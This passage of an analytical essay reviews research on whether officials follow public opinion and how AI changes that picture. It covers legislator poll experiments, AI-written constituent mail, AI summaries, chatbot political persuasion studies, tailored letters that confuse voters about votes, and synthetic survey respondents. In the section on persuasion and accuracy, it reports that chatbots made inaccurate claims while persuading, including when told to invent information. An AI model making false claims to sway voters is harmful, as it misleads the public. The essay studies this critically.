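Both intervals include zero, but that doesn't overturn the original finding, because Butler and Nickerson asked whether votes came closer to district opinion and didn't have to assume anything about who talks to whom. Still, the wide intervals suggest that one bill in one small legislature can provide only limited evidence.

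### A dashboard that few legislators opened

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) describes a much larger experiment. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing local opinion on issues such as abortion, gun background checks and the minimum wage, but only 11% logged in. In a repeat of the study, only 2.3% did.

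*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) gives an early account of the first study, in which the researchers tried hard to get officials to look at the data. They hired designers who had worked for political clients, tested the site on legislators and staff, sent three rounds of emails, and made phone calls. The invitations stressed that the data came from a large academic survey with no partisan sponsor. Even so, only 14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans looked at it.

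Each legislator could see results on four of eight issues. Half could see estimates for their own districts, while the other half could see only figures for their region of the country, from which they should have learned little. Two weeks after the last invitation, a researcher with no visible connection to the project asked legislators to estimate opinion in their districts on all eight issues.

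| What the legislator could see on the issue | Average error in estimating district opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 |
| Regional figures only | 15.8 |
| Nothing | 17.9 |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The district figures also didn't noticeably change legislators' own positions or how they said they would vote.

This is better evidence of legislators' interest in polls than of the effect of reading one. Only 22% of those who logged in, about 56 people, answered the later survey, and 19 of them were Republicans. The results don't rule out that the data reduced errors by as much as 6 points, or about a third. But if 11% of legislators look at the data and their errors fall by 6 points, the average error among everyone invited falls by less than 0.7 points.

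Legislators misjudged opinion by nearly 18 points, but about 81% of their stated voting intentions still matched the district's view on issues where one side had a clear majority. This complicates the optimists' case, because correcting an error changes an official's vote only if it also changes what the official thinks is worth doing. For example, a legislator who thinks that 60% of constituents favor background checks when 85% do will still vote for them.

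Two-thirds of the legislators surveyed said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them. Elected officials could be expected to say this, but it fits poorly with how few of them opened the site.

### German speeches before and after a poll

Governments read opinion research when they order it themselves. Germany's Federal Press Office was spending about two million euros a year on such research when Malte Spitz, a Green Party politician, sued for access. Spitz and journalists from *Der Spiegel* copied more than 10,000 pages by hand. The pages included 125 reports from 2009 to 2013, addressed to Chancellor Angela Merkel and sent to the whole cabinet.

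Hager and Hilbig compared what cabinet members said just before and just after each report arrived. Suppose a report on taxes went out on June 10. Cabinet members speaking on June 5 and June 15 belong to the same government and face much the same political climate, but only the later speakers could draw on the report. If speeches suddenly become more like the report after June 10, the report is the most likely reason.

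That reasoning fails if officials timed reports to suit speeches they had already planned. Hager and Hilbig argue that contracting rules and fieldwork made the exact dates hard to control, and found reports didn't cluster before state elections or sittings of parliament.

The researchers measured two kinds of change. The first was whether ministers talked about the same things as the reports, which they measured by scoring the similarity of the words in each pair of documents from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Similarity averaged 0.126 and rose by 0.014 after a report arrived. In speeches to parliament, it rose by 0.047. Leading opposition members, who hadn't seen the reports, showed no clear change, though that estimate is imprecise.

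To see whether ministers took the public's side, research assistants rated pairs of documents from −3 (strong disagreement with the opinion in the report) to 3 (strong agreement). They didn't know whether a speech came before or after the report. Based on 214 pairs, the estimated rise in agreement after the report was about 0.2 points.

Hager and Hilbig think politicians choose between these responses according to how much voters care about the issue. When voters care a great deal, a minister who suddenly changes position looks like an opportunist, so it is safer to talk about the issue without changing position. When few people follow an issue, talking about it more gains little, but a minister can move toward the majority's position without much embarrassment. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

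| Change after a report arrived | Salient issues | Less salient issues |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in words | 0.015 (0.008) | 0.013 (0.009) |
| Agreement with the public | 0.13 (0.12) | 0.19 (0.06) |

The explanation is plausible, but these figures barely support it. Similarity rose by almost the same amount on both kinds of issue. The gap in agreement is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. Hager and Hilbig themselves call the differences noisy.

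Even the change in agreement may not reflect a change in the government's plans. One example begins with a report that Germans were worried about rising energy prices. Six days later, a government press release said Merkel sympathized with people's concerns about electricity prices. She could have said so while planning to cut energy taxes, raise them or leave them alone. If the government had already settled its policy, the statement may have been crafted talk.

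The design also couldn't have detected a change in law. It compares documents from within about three weeks of a report, because too much else changes over longer periods. Few governments can rewrite a policy in three weeks. The effect on speech seemed to fade as Hager and Hilbig widened the window, which is some reason to doubt that it led to anything more lasting.

### What could reconcile the results

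The three projects found three different things, but they also differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Who wanted the data | Issues | When it arrived | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson | Researchers offered it | One little-noticed spending measure | Before a vote on it | Votes |
| Kalla and Porter | Researchers offered it | Eight prominent issues | At no particular point | Beliefs and stated positions |
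| Hager and Hilbig | The government ordered it | Mostly issues voters found pressing | While ministers were preparing speeches | Speeches and other public statements |

Salience could explain why New Mexico's legislators responded to data on voters' opinions and the dashboard's users didn't. A legislator deciding on a tax rebate may have no other evidence of what the district thinks and no record to defend. On abortion, the same legislator has a party position, past votes and years of hearing from both sides. Kalla suggests that legislators may now see themselves more as participants in national party fights than as delegates for a district, or may care mainly about their most influential constituents.

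If salience is the explanation, polls would change officials' votes most on the issues voters pay least attention to. Jacobs and Shapiro want officials to follow the public most closely on large, visible questions, which is nearly the opposite.

A difference in timing fits the results just as well. The New Mexico survey dealt with a decision that legislators were about to make, while the dashboard covered eight issues that might not come up for months. A governor with ten days to sign or veto a rent cap would probably read a poll about it, but might not have read the same poll on a website the previous autumn.

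The effect of trust in the source is harder to judge. German ministers received their reports from the government's own press office, with a summary signed by its head. No legislator or staff member wrote to question the dashboard's credibility, but people who delete an invitation rarely explain why. Officials may also find reasons to distrust results they dislike. Kalla and Porter cite Butler and Dynes's research on how politicians discount the opinions of constituents who disagree with them.

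New Mexico's legislators used the data without having asked for it, so whether an official asked can't be the whole explanation. A request makes it more likely that someone will read the results, but it may also mean the official already has a use in mind, such as finding the best explanation for a veto.

Officials can also learn that they were wrong about voters without changing their own opinions. In another interview with Grossmann, the political scientist Adam Thal reports that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them did little to change their opinions. The earlier formula for an official's policy predicts this when the official puts a high weight on personal preference.

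Researchers could separate these explanations by offering legislators polls on both prominent and obscure bills, some just before a vote and some months earlier. So far, the evidence suggests only that accurate opinion data can change votes, at least on a low-profile bill that is about to come up, and that officials don't necessarily use such data when it is available. Because the dashboard was already free, AI's effect on the price of polling may not be enough to change that.

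### When a machine writes the letter

Most officials still learn what voters think from the people who contact them. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told Congress that only one in seven eligible citizens had contacted their representative in the past year. AI makes writing to officials easier, which could lead new people to write or make all messages harder to interpret.

Early research tested whether officials could distinguish machine-written letters from letters written by people. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators both kinds, using an early language model for the machine-written ones. Legislators largely failed to tell them apart and answered both at similar rates. The more pressing question now is what officials can learn from a letter that a real constituent used a machine to write.

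A letter written with AI help may contain reasons that its sender never thought of. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each person from a rating out of 100, a few bullet points or a paragraph the person had written. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually slightly. They weren't writing to officials, and people may take more care when they are. Still, a tenant who types "I support the rent cap" could easily send the governor three polished arguments about housing supply that came from the AI.

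Officials have also learned from letters how much people care. McCabe writes in *arguing with the machine* that a representative who disagreed with a constituent's rebuttal could once still respect the effort behind it, but that anyone with a cheap subscription can now produce 2,500 words in seconds.

Suppose 6,200 people in a district support a rent cap and 3,000 oppose it. Before AI, one supporter in fifty and one opponent in ten write to their legislator, who receives 124 letters in favor and 300 against. The legislator gets the wrong idea about which side is larger but learns that opponents care more. If AI makes writing so easy that one person in ten on each side does it, the legislator receives 620 letters in favor and 300 against. The letters now reflect the balance of opinion but no longer show which side cares more.

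This could help the people in Verba's study who had serious needs but rarely contacted anyone. It would help them less if organized groups adopted the tools first. Either way, a legislator who interprets the mail as before will draw the wrong conclusions.

Officials also use AI to reply to constituents. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust by making communication more personal and responsive. The Fulcrum reports that Mark Sewards, a British member of Parliament, introduced a chatbot called "AI Mark" because he couldn't keep up with constituents' messages. It defends the idea by arguing that the alternative is often no real answer. A constituent could get a prompt and thoughtful reply from such a system even if nobody in the office learned what was in the message.

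### Summaries of what constituents think

An office that receives 20,000 messages about rents could have a language model summarize them. Putting a half-page summary in the morning briefing would solve part of the problem with the dashboard, because the official wouldn't have to look for it. Whoever designs the summary would also gain some influence over the official.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) gives some idea of how much the framing could matter. In a randomized experiment, 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics, some with an AI-generated summary that leaned one way or the other. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. The participants were members of the public reading about an issue, and an experienced legislator reading about constituents may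 be more skeptical, though perhaps also more hurried. Some leaders already use AI for related tasks. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, admitted using it to study proposals before voting on them, according to The Fulcrum.

A summary can mislead without containing an error. "Constituents are worried about rising rents" and "constituents are worried that landlords will stop building" could both be true of the same 20,000 messages, and a governor who read only the second might feel free to veto a rent cap. Researchers could use Butler and Nickerson's design to study this by giving AI summaries of constituent mail to half of a legislature before a vote and seeing whether those members voted differently.

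In the meantime, an office can check a summary with little effort by having a staff member read 100 messages chosen at random and count how many favor the cap. The share in that sample will usually be within about 10 points of the true share among all 20,000. This would expose a badly slanted summary, but it wouldn't reveal whether the people who wrote in are unrepresentative of voters.

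## Whether messages can spare officials the cost of ignoring opinion

A governor who vetoes a rent cap that 62% of voters want can try to limit the political damage by arguing that rent caps do harm, so that fewer people want one, by giving the cap's supporters a reason to forgive the veto, or by keeping voters from working out what happened. If none of these works, an official gains nothing from simulated responsiveness.

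### What legislators' letters changed

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which sitting state legislators sent their constituents official letters with randomly assigned content (Broockman and Butler 2017, *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*). Many of the letters took positions that the recipients opposed. The researchers then surveyed constituents without revealing any connection to the letters.

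In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler describe two experiments. In the first, some constituents received a letter in which their legislator took a position they opposed, and others received no letter. In the second, letters explained the legislator's position either very briefly or in detail. Voters often adopted the legislator's position, and detailed reasons made little difference. Voters also didn't rate legislators lower for taking positions they had opposed.

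If giving detailed reasons adds little to simply stating a position, finding the best of a hundred reasons probably adds little too. A governor could get most of the benefit just by announcing opposition to the cap. Broockman and Butler think voters often defer to politicians' judgment. If so, officials could ignore public opinion on some issues with few political consequences long before AI.

According to the summary of the experiments, a legislator who announces a position "will face no repercussions in the next election." This claim goes too far because the researchers measured opinions of the legislator, not votes, and the letters gave only the legislator's side. Tenants may also defer less to a legislator on their own rent than on matters they have rarely thought about.

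### How far AI moves opinion

Early chatbots roughly matched existing campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude with videos of human advocates and real campaign ads. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 points for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay in-state college tuition. In the second experiment, the chatbot did no better than ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

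Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models from four companies. On the same tuition policy, a conversation raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign ad by 13.5. On a $15 federal minimum wage, conversations raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers took the ad's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

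These comparisons also leave out how much attention each method needs. The typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can show a 30-second ad to someone watching a ball game, but that person may not want to debate the minimum wage with a chatbot.

In the largest study, which was British, 19 models argued for positions on 707 issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points.

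Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, seem to disagree about conversation. They had GPT-4 try four approaches to changing Americans' minds on immigration and schools:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn conversation in which the model asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change.

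Most of these approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The questioning approach was often the weakest.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a conversation that works 41% better moves them by about 4.2 points, a gain of 1.2. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed that gain and would almost certainly have missed a 0.43-point gain from tailoring.

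There is some contrary evidence on tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal data about its debating opponents. When the AI and human debaters were not equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. But this compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how much the personal data contributed. The title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI's lead may also extend to professionals.

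An official who defies voters on one issue still needs their votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) therefore bears more directly on reelection. In this study, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points.

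Stated voting intentions moved less in the United States. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose 2.1 points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose 1.4 points after the pro-Trump one.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that discussing a candidate's policies changed people's preference between the candidates more than discussing personality did. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in their effect on stated votes. Neither result suggests that an appealing image can easily substitute for policy, which is what Druckman and Jacobs think presidents hoped.

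The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect right after | Share left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 Americans | 2.5 to 4 points | No follow-up reported |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 10,417 | About 13 points on immigration | 57% after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 British adults | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% after a month |
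| Lin and colleagues, U.S. experiment | More than 2,300 Americans | 2 to 3 points between candidates | About a third after a month |
| Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026 | 19,145 | 20.3 points on immigration, 13.6 on the minimum wage | Measured only right after |

### Whether persuasive messages are less accurate

Picking the most persuasive of many drafts makes a campaign's messages less accurate if inaccurate drafts tend to persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that their chatbots made and rated 81% of them accurate. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. But it lowered the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims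 would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all conditions.

The researchers also tried something close to automated message testing. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source models, selecting replies this way added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion. The researchers suggest that those models' replies may be too alike for selection to help much. Such similarity is also a reason to doubt the value of testing a hundred paraphrases of one argument.

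Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they also got more wrong. The false claims themselves didn't seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A campaign that removed false claims might therefore lose little persuasive power.

The link between facts and persuasion doesn't always hold either. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

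### From paid participants to voters

Most of these experiments paid people to read or reply, so they left out the cost of getting voters' attention. Chen and colleagues tried to include that cost in a 2025 study. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of 26% to 52%. In the earlier example of a governor campaigning against the cap, a saving of about 31% was enough to change the decision. But Chen and colleagues also concluded that campaigns could reach far more people with traditional methods.

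Low reach limits how many minds AI texting can change. The response rates that one vendor described imply 5 to 20 long conversations for every 1,000 voters. If these worked as well as the conversations about immigration, which had an effect of 20.3 points, they would change the minds of one to four people per 1,000, far fewer than the 120 the governor needs to bring support for the cap down from 62% to 50%.

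*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment whose title states its finding, gives more reason for doubt. It recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers invited 4.97 million people, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000. Participants received payment for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the study's platform.

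This is closer to everyday use of AI than a single conversation in a survey, so it should count heavily against assuming that effects of 10 or 20 points would carry over to an election. However, the participants were more politically engaged than registered voters in general, which may have made them harder to persuade. The result also doesn't show that open argument fails, since covert persuasion may have to be gentler. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

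Getting people to act may be easier than changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 British adults in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while most signatures came from existing supporters.

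This suggests that the governor may find it more practical to rouse landlords who already oppose the cap than to convert tenants. Ordinary message tests usually ask about opinions or voting intentions, so a campaign that wants its supporters to turn out could pick the wrong message by choosing the one that changes the most minds.

### Excusing an unpopular vote

An official can change what people think the official did about a policy without changing their views of the policy itself. The political scientists Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Parks Van Houweling studied this in early 2007, while the Senate was debating immigration reform. They arranged for every U.S. senator to receive two letters, one from a constituent who favored reform and one from a constituent who opposed it (Chipman 2015, *Neil Malhotra*).

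Senators were as likely to answer people who disagreed with them as people who agreed, and they were generally open about how they had voted. But most added different details depending on the reader's views. A senator might truthfully tell a supporter of immigration about an amendment to allow more green cards for parents of citizens, and an opponent about a vote for more border security money.

The researchers then asked people to read either a tailored or an untailored letter and recall how the senator had voted on the immigration bill. Nearly everyone who read an untailored letter got it right. Tailoring cut accuracy almost in half, to about what guessing would produce, although every letter stated the vote.

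This is unusually direct evidence for simulated responsiveness. It is also consistent with the small benefit from tailoring in the AI experiments, because the chatbots fitted an argument to a person, while the senators chose which of their own actions to mention. Weak results for tailoring therefore don't show that the senators' approach is weak.

Suppose the governor vetoes the cap and writes to its supporters about a new program of legal aid for tenants facing eviction. Without the letters, a veto would lose 31 votes per thousand, and the governor will accept losing at most 20. If half the people who read the letter wrongly conclude that the governor signed the cap, and they don't switch their votes, then whether the letters reduce the loss to an acceptable level depends on how many people read them.

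| Share of potential switchers who read the letter | Votes lost per thousand | Governor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One in seven | 29 | Signs |
| Half | 23 | Signs |
| 71% | 20 | Vetoes |
| All | 16 | Vetoes |

The first row shows what the governor could expect from answering only people who write in, if one in seven citizens do, the same share who contact their member of Congress. AI could matter more by making it cheap to send a different letter to every voter. Malhotra pointed out that the senators knew only each writer's position on one issue, and that more data could make their letters much better.

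The table probably exaggerates the effect for a governor. A veto of a popular bill makes the news, so many voters would already know about it when the letter arrived. It seems easier to confuse voters about a senator's vote on one of several immigration measures, or about a weak rent cap that the governor did sign.

### When campaign talk carries information

Voters who can't follow everything an official does may rely on what the official said as a candidate. Campaign promises are easy to make and aren't binding, so sensible voters would ignore them if every candidate claimed to share voters' aims. But in the mathematical model in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017), some candidates gain by admitting that they disagree with voters.

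In the model, a politician either shares the voter's aims or leans toward one of two policies. After the election, the winner privately learns which policy the evidence favors and chooses one. The voter sees the choice but not the evidence, and uses the choice to judge the politician's aims. The winner's payoff is

*c* + *v* − (*a* − *s* − *θ*)² + *kV*(*p̂*)

where *c* is the benefit of holding office and *v* is a constant that makes office equally attractive to both kinds of politician when reputation doesn't matter. The policy chosen is *a*, the policy that would suit the voter best is *s*, and *θ* is the politician's bias, which is zero for one who shares the voter's aims. The last term is the value of a good reputation. It rises with *p̂*, the voter's final belief that the politician shares those aims, and *k* measures how much the politician cares.

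Signing the rent cap is policy 0, vetoing it is policy 10, and *s* measures the strength of the evidence that the cap would do harm, from 0 to 10. Voters who knew the evidence would want a veto whenever *s* was above 5, while a governor with a bias of 2 would want one whenever *s* was above 3.

If voters don't know which kind of governor they have, a veto makes them suspicious, because a biased governor is more likely to issue one. Both kinds therefore sign the cap more often than they think they should. The next table shows the results if a strong concern for reputation raises the level of evidence each needs for a veto by 4. Every value of *s* is equally likely, and mistakes harm voters more the further *s* is from 5. Harm is measured in arbitrary units.

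| Governor | Vetoes if *s* is above | Cost of mistakes to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Known to share voters' aims | 5 | 0 |
| Known to lean toward a veto | 3 | 2 |
| Shares voters' aims, but voters are unsure | 9 | 8 |
| Leans toward a veto, but voters are unsure | 7 | 2 |

Kartik and Van Weelden write that "a known devil may be better than an unknown angel." If the two kinds of governor are equally common, voters lose 5 on average under an unknown governor but only 2 under one who openly leans toward a veto.

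Admitting a difference in aims can win a candidate votes because voters can fully believe the admission, but only partly believe a claim to share their aims. Candidates who share voters' aims always say so, while those who don't sometimes make the same claim and sometimes admit the difference. An admission can win votes only if politicians care a lot about reputation compared with policy, and at least as much about holding office. If they cared nothing about reputation, all of them would claim to agree with voters, and voters would learn nothing from the claim.

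When few candidates share voters' aims, voters do better if candidates' statements are uninformative. If some candidates admit that their aims differ from voters', the other candidates' claims become more believable. Those others then have a reputation to protect and more reason to pander. When more candidates share voters' aims, informative statements can help voters.

Voters in the model know candidates' incentives, so a campaign would gain nothing by testing many wordings of "I share your values." The people who misremembered senators' votes were easier to mislead than the model's voters. The model also assumes that voters can see which policy the official chose, so it does not cover a governor who passes off a weak bill as a strong one.

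Voters aren't necessarily worse off when an official's decision escapes their notice. If voters couldn't see the decision, each governor would follow their own judgment, and the average cost in the example would be 1, much less than 5. But if concern for reputation raised the levels by only 1, to 6 and 4, the average cost would be 0.5. Kartik and Van Weelden prove more generally that when voters are unsure of an official's aims, some concern for reputation helps voters, but too much harms them.

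### Why hidden testing escapes the penalty for using AI

Voters may also dislike a campaign's methods. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

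On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated outreach by AI more than half a point less acceptable. They also rated the organization behind it about half a point lower. They saw the outreach as more threatening to their freedom and less beneficial, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But using AI made no clear difference to their willingness to take part. People also rated outreach meant to persuade worse than outreach meant to inform, though the penalty for combining AI with persuasion was no larger than the sum of the two separate penalties.

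In a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the AAPC's foundation, respondents objected most to AI that could deceive them (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*).

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable if undisclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| Imitation of the campaign's own candidate's voice | 84% | 80% |
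| Writing fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that voters were more comfortable with "back-office" uses such as analyzing data.

Message testing avoids the penalty mainly because voters don't see it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told participants about the chatbot, but nobody tells viewers that an ad about apartment construction outperformed 99 other drafts in tests on synthetic respondents. If a person wrote the ad and an actor read it, a label for AI-generated content wouldn't apply. Even if a campaign disclosed the testing, many voters might regard it as ordinary data analysis.

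Public disapproval may therefore push campaigns away from chatbots, whose arguments voters can question, and toward AI that voters never see. This wouldn't make the messages more honest. A governor could use AI to find the most misleading description of a weak bill, read it aloud at the signing, and avoid the disapproval entirely.

### When opponents test their attacks

Tenant groups can use the same tools. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had chatbots argue against each participant's existing view, and opinion moved in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model, moved people 26 points toward the more liberal position and 12 points toward the more conservative one. Different people heard each side, so the gap may come from differences between the two groups. If it doesn't, AI would help supporters of a rent cap more than it helps the governor.

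Opponents can most easily counter an official whose defense depends on confusing voters. Suppose the governor's tailored letters reach everyone who might switch votes over the veto, cutting the loss from 31 votes per thousand to about 16. If a rival told three in ten of the people the letters misled that "the governor vetoed the rent cap," the loss would rise to just above 20, enough for the governor to sign the bill instead. The weak bill is harder to attack, because the rival has to explain its exemptions to people who have heard that the state now has a cap.

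Tailoring also creates evidence against the official. A tenant group could publish the governor's letter to a renter next to the letter to a landlord, and 100,000 different letters would give opponents many more pairs to compare. Kartik and Van Weelden note that George W. Bush's presidential campaigns exploited perceptions of Al Gore as "willing to say anything" and John Kerry as a "flip-flopper." In their model, voters have a sensible reason to care about such attacks, because an official whose aims are unclear may pander once in office.

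Timing helps rivals too. In the experiments, about a third to three-fifths of the effect remained after a month or so. If the governor explains the veto two years before the election, the effect may have worn off by the time people vote, while a rival can wait until the last week. The governor could keep repeating the explanation, but that costs money and reminds voters of the veto.

Competition doesn't ensure that voters become better informed. If the governor's best message is the misleading permit figure and the tenant groups' best is an equally misleading story about one greedy landlord, their effects on the vote may cancel out, leaving people with two bad arguments. Landlords who outspend tenants could also keep the advantage that Hewitt and colleagues calculated for richer campaigns.

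Rivals may not reply at all on issues that few voters follow. For example, a legislator who opposed a bill on how quickly landlords must return deposits could send constituents a letter like those in Broockman and Butler's experiments without a rival answering it.

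## Whether simulated voters can stand in for real ones

A governor who wants to know what tenants think of a rent cap could ask a language model instead of polling them. Some governments already do similar things, and eWEEK's examples include predicting how rural voters would react to a climate bill and how neighborhoods would react to new zoning rules. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that companies such as Aaru and Electric Twin use AI agents to simulate survey respondents. If the simulated tenants' answers differ from real tenants' views, even a governor who wants to follow public opinion will misjudge it.

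### How to build a synthetic respondent

The simplest method is to describe a person and ask a model how that person would answer. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* did this by giving GPT-4o-mini a paragraph on each of 1,500 real respondents, listing their traits and party. With some models, researchers can also read the probability of each answer. If the model gives "support" a probability of 85% and "oppose" 15%, they draw an answer at random with those probabilities.

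A second method fits the simulation to survey data, either by training the model further on past answers or by adjusting its output. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) adjusted the output in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. If 95% of simulated Democrats supported a policy that 80% of real Democrats supported, they shifted the simulated answers until the percentages matched. They also gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which it disagreed with its party.

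The most demanding method copies a particular person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with 1,052 people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) reports that these agents matched the interviewees' survey answers almost as well as the interviewees matched their own when asked again. Novelli and colleagues call a copy that keeps exchanging data with its original a "digital twin". A party that wanted thousands of twins would need a lot of private information about voters' politics and would have to interview those voters first, which would use up much of the saving from simulating them.

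Early results were mixed. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of real Americans and found that its answers resembled those of people in matching groups. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared AI-generated answers with a major American election survey. According to Porter's summary, 48% of the relationships estimated from the AI-generated answers differed significantly from those estimated from human answers, and nearly a third of those that differed ran in the opposite direction. Models have improved a lot since then, so recent tests are a better guide.

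An official might want to learn how many people support a policy, how opinion differs between and within groups, or how a message would change opinion. A simulation can estimate one of these well and the others badly.

### Average opinion

Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found an error of about 4 percentage points on Donald Trump's approval rating, which is typical of a poll of 100 people. Errors were much larger on new questions and on those that divide the parties less. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a reason to publicize such failures.

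Academic results also vary with the question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that four models reproduced overall answers to two long-running surveys reasonably well. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy choices and found an average error of 31 percentage points. Every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real people. Guessing 50% on all eight questions would have given an average error of about 9 points. Using the original questionnaires didn't help.

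Some opinions are hard for any method to predict. Ku, Liu and Hsu (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three models on a survey from Taiwan's 2024 election. The models correctly predicted 52% of answers to questions they hadn't seen, with accuracy ranging from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on sovereignty. A conventional statistical model trained on the same population did only 6 points better overall.

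This pattern is a problem for the governor because the simulation is likely to be least reliable on the details that separate the strong bill from the weak one. People have written much more about "rent control" than about a 10% cap that exempts new tenants, so a model has less information to draw on when asked about the cap.

### Differences between and within groups

A simulation can get the average right by accident. In an earlier example, 80% of renters and 35% of homeowners supported a rent cap. Suppose every persona gives its group's most common answer, so all the renters support the cap and all the homeowners oppose it.

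| | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 80% | 100% |
| Owners | 35% | 0% |
| District where 60% rent | 62% | 60% |
| District where 40% rent | 53% | 40% |

In the first district, the simulation looks excellent, although it assigns the wrong opinion to about a quarter of adults, namely the renters who don't support the cap and the owners who do. In the second, it shows only a minority supporting the cap when a majority does.

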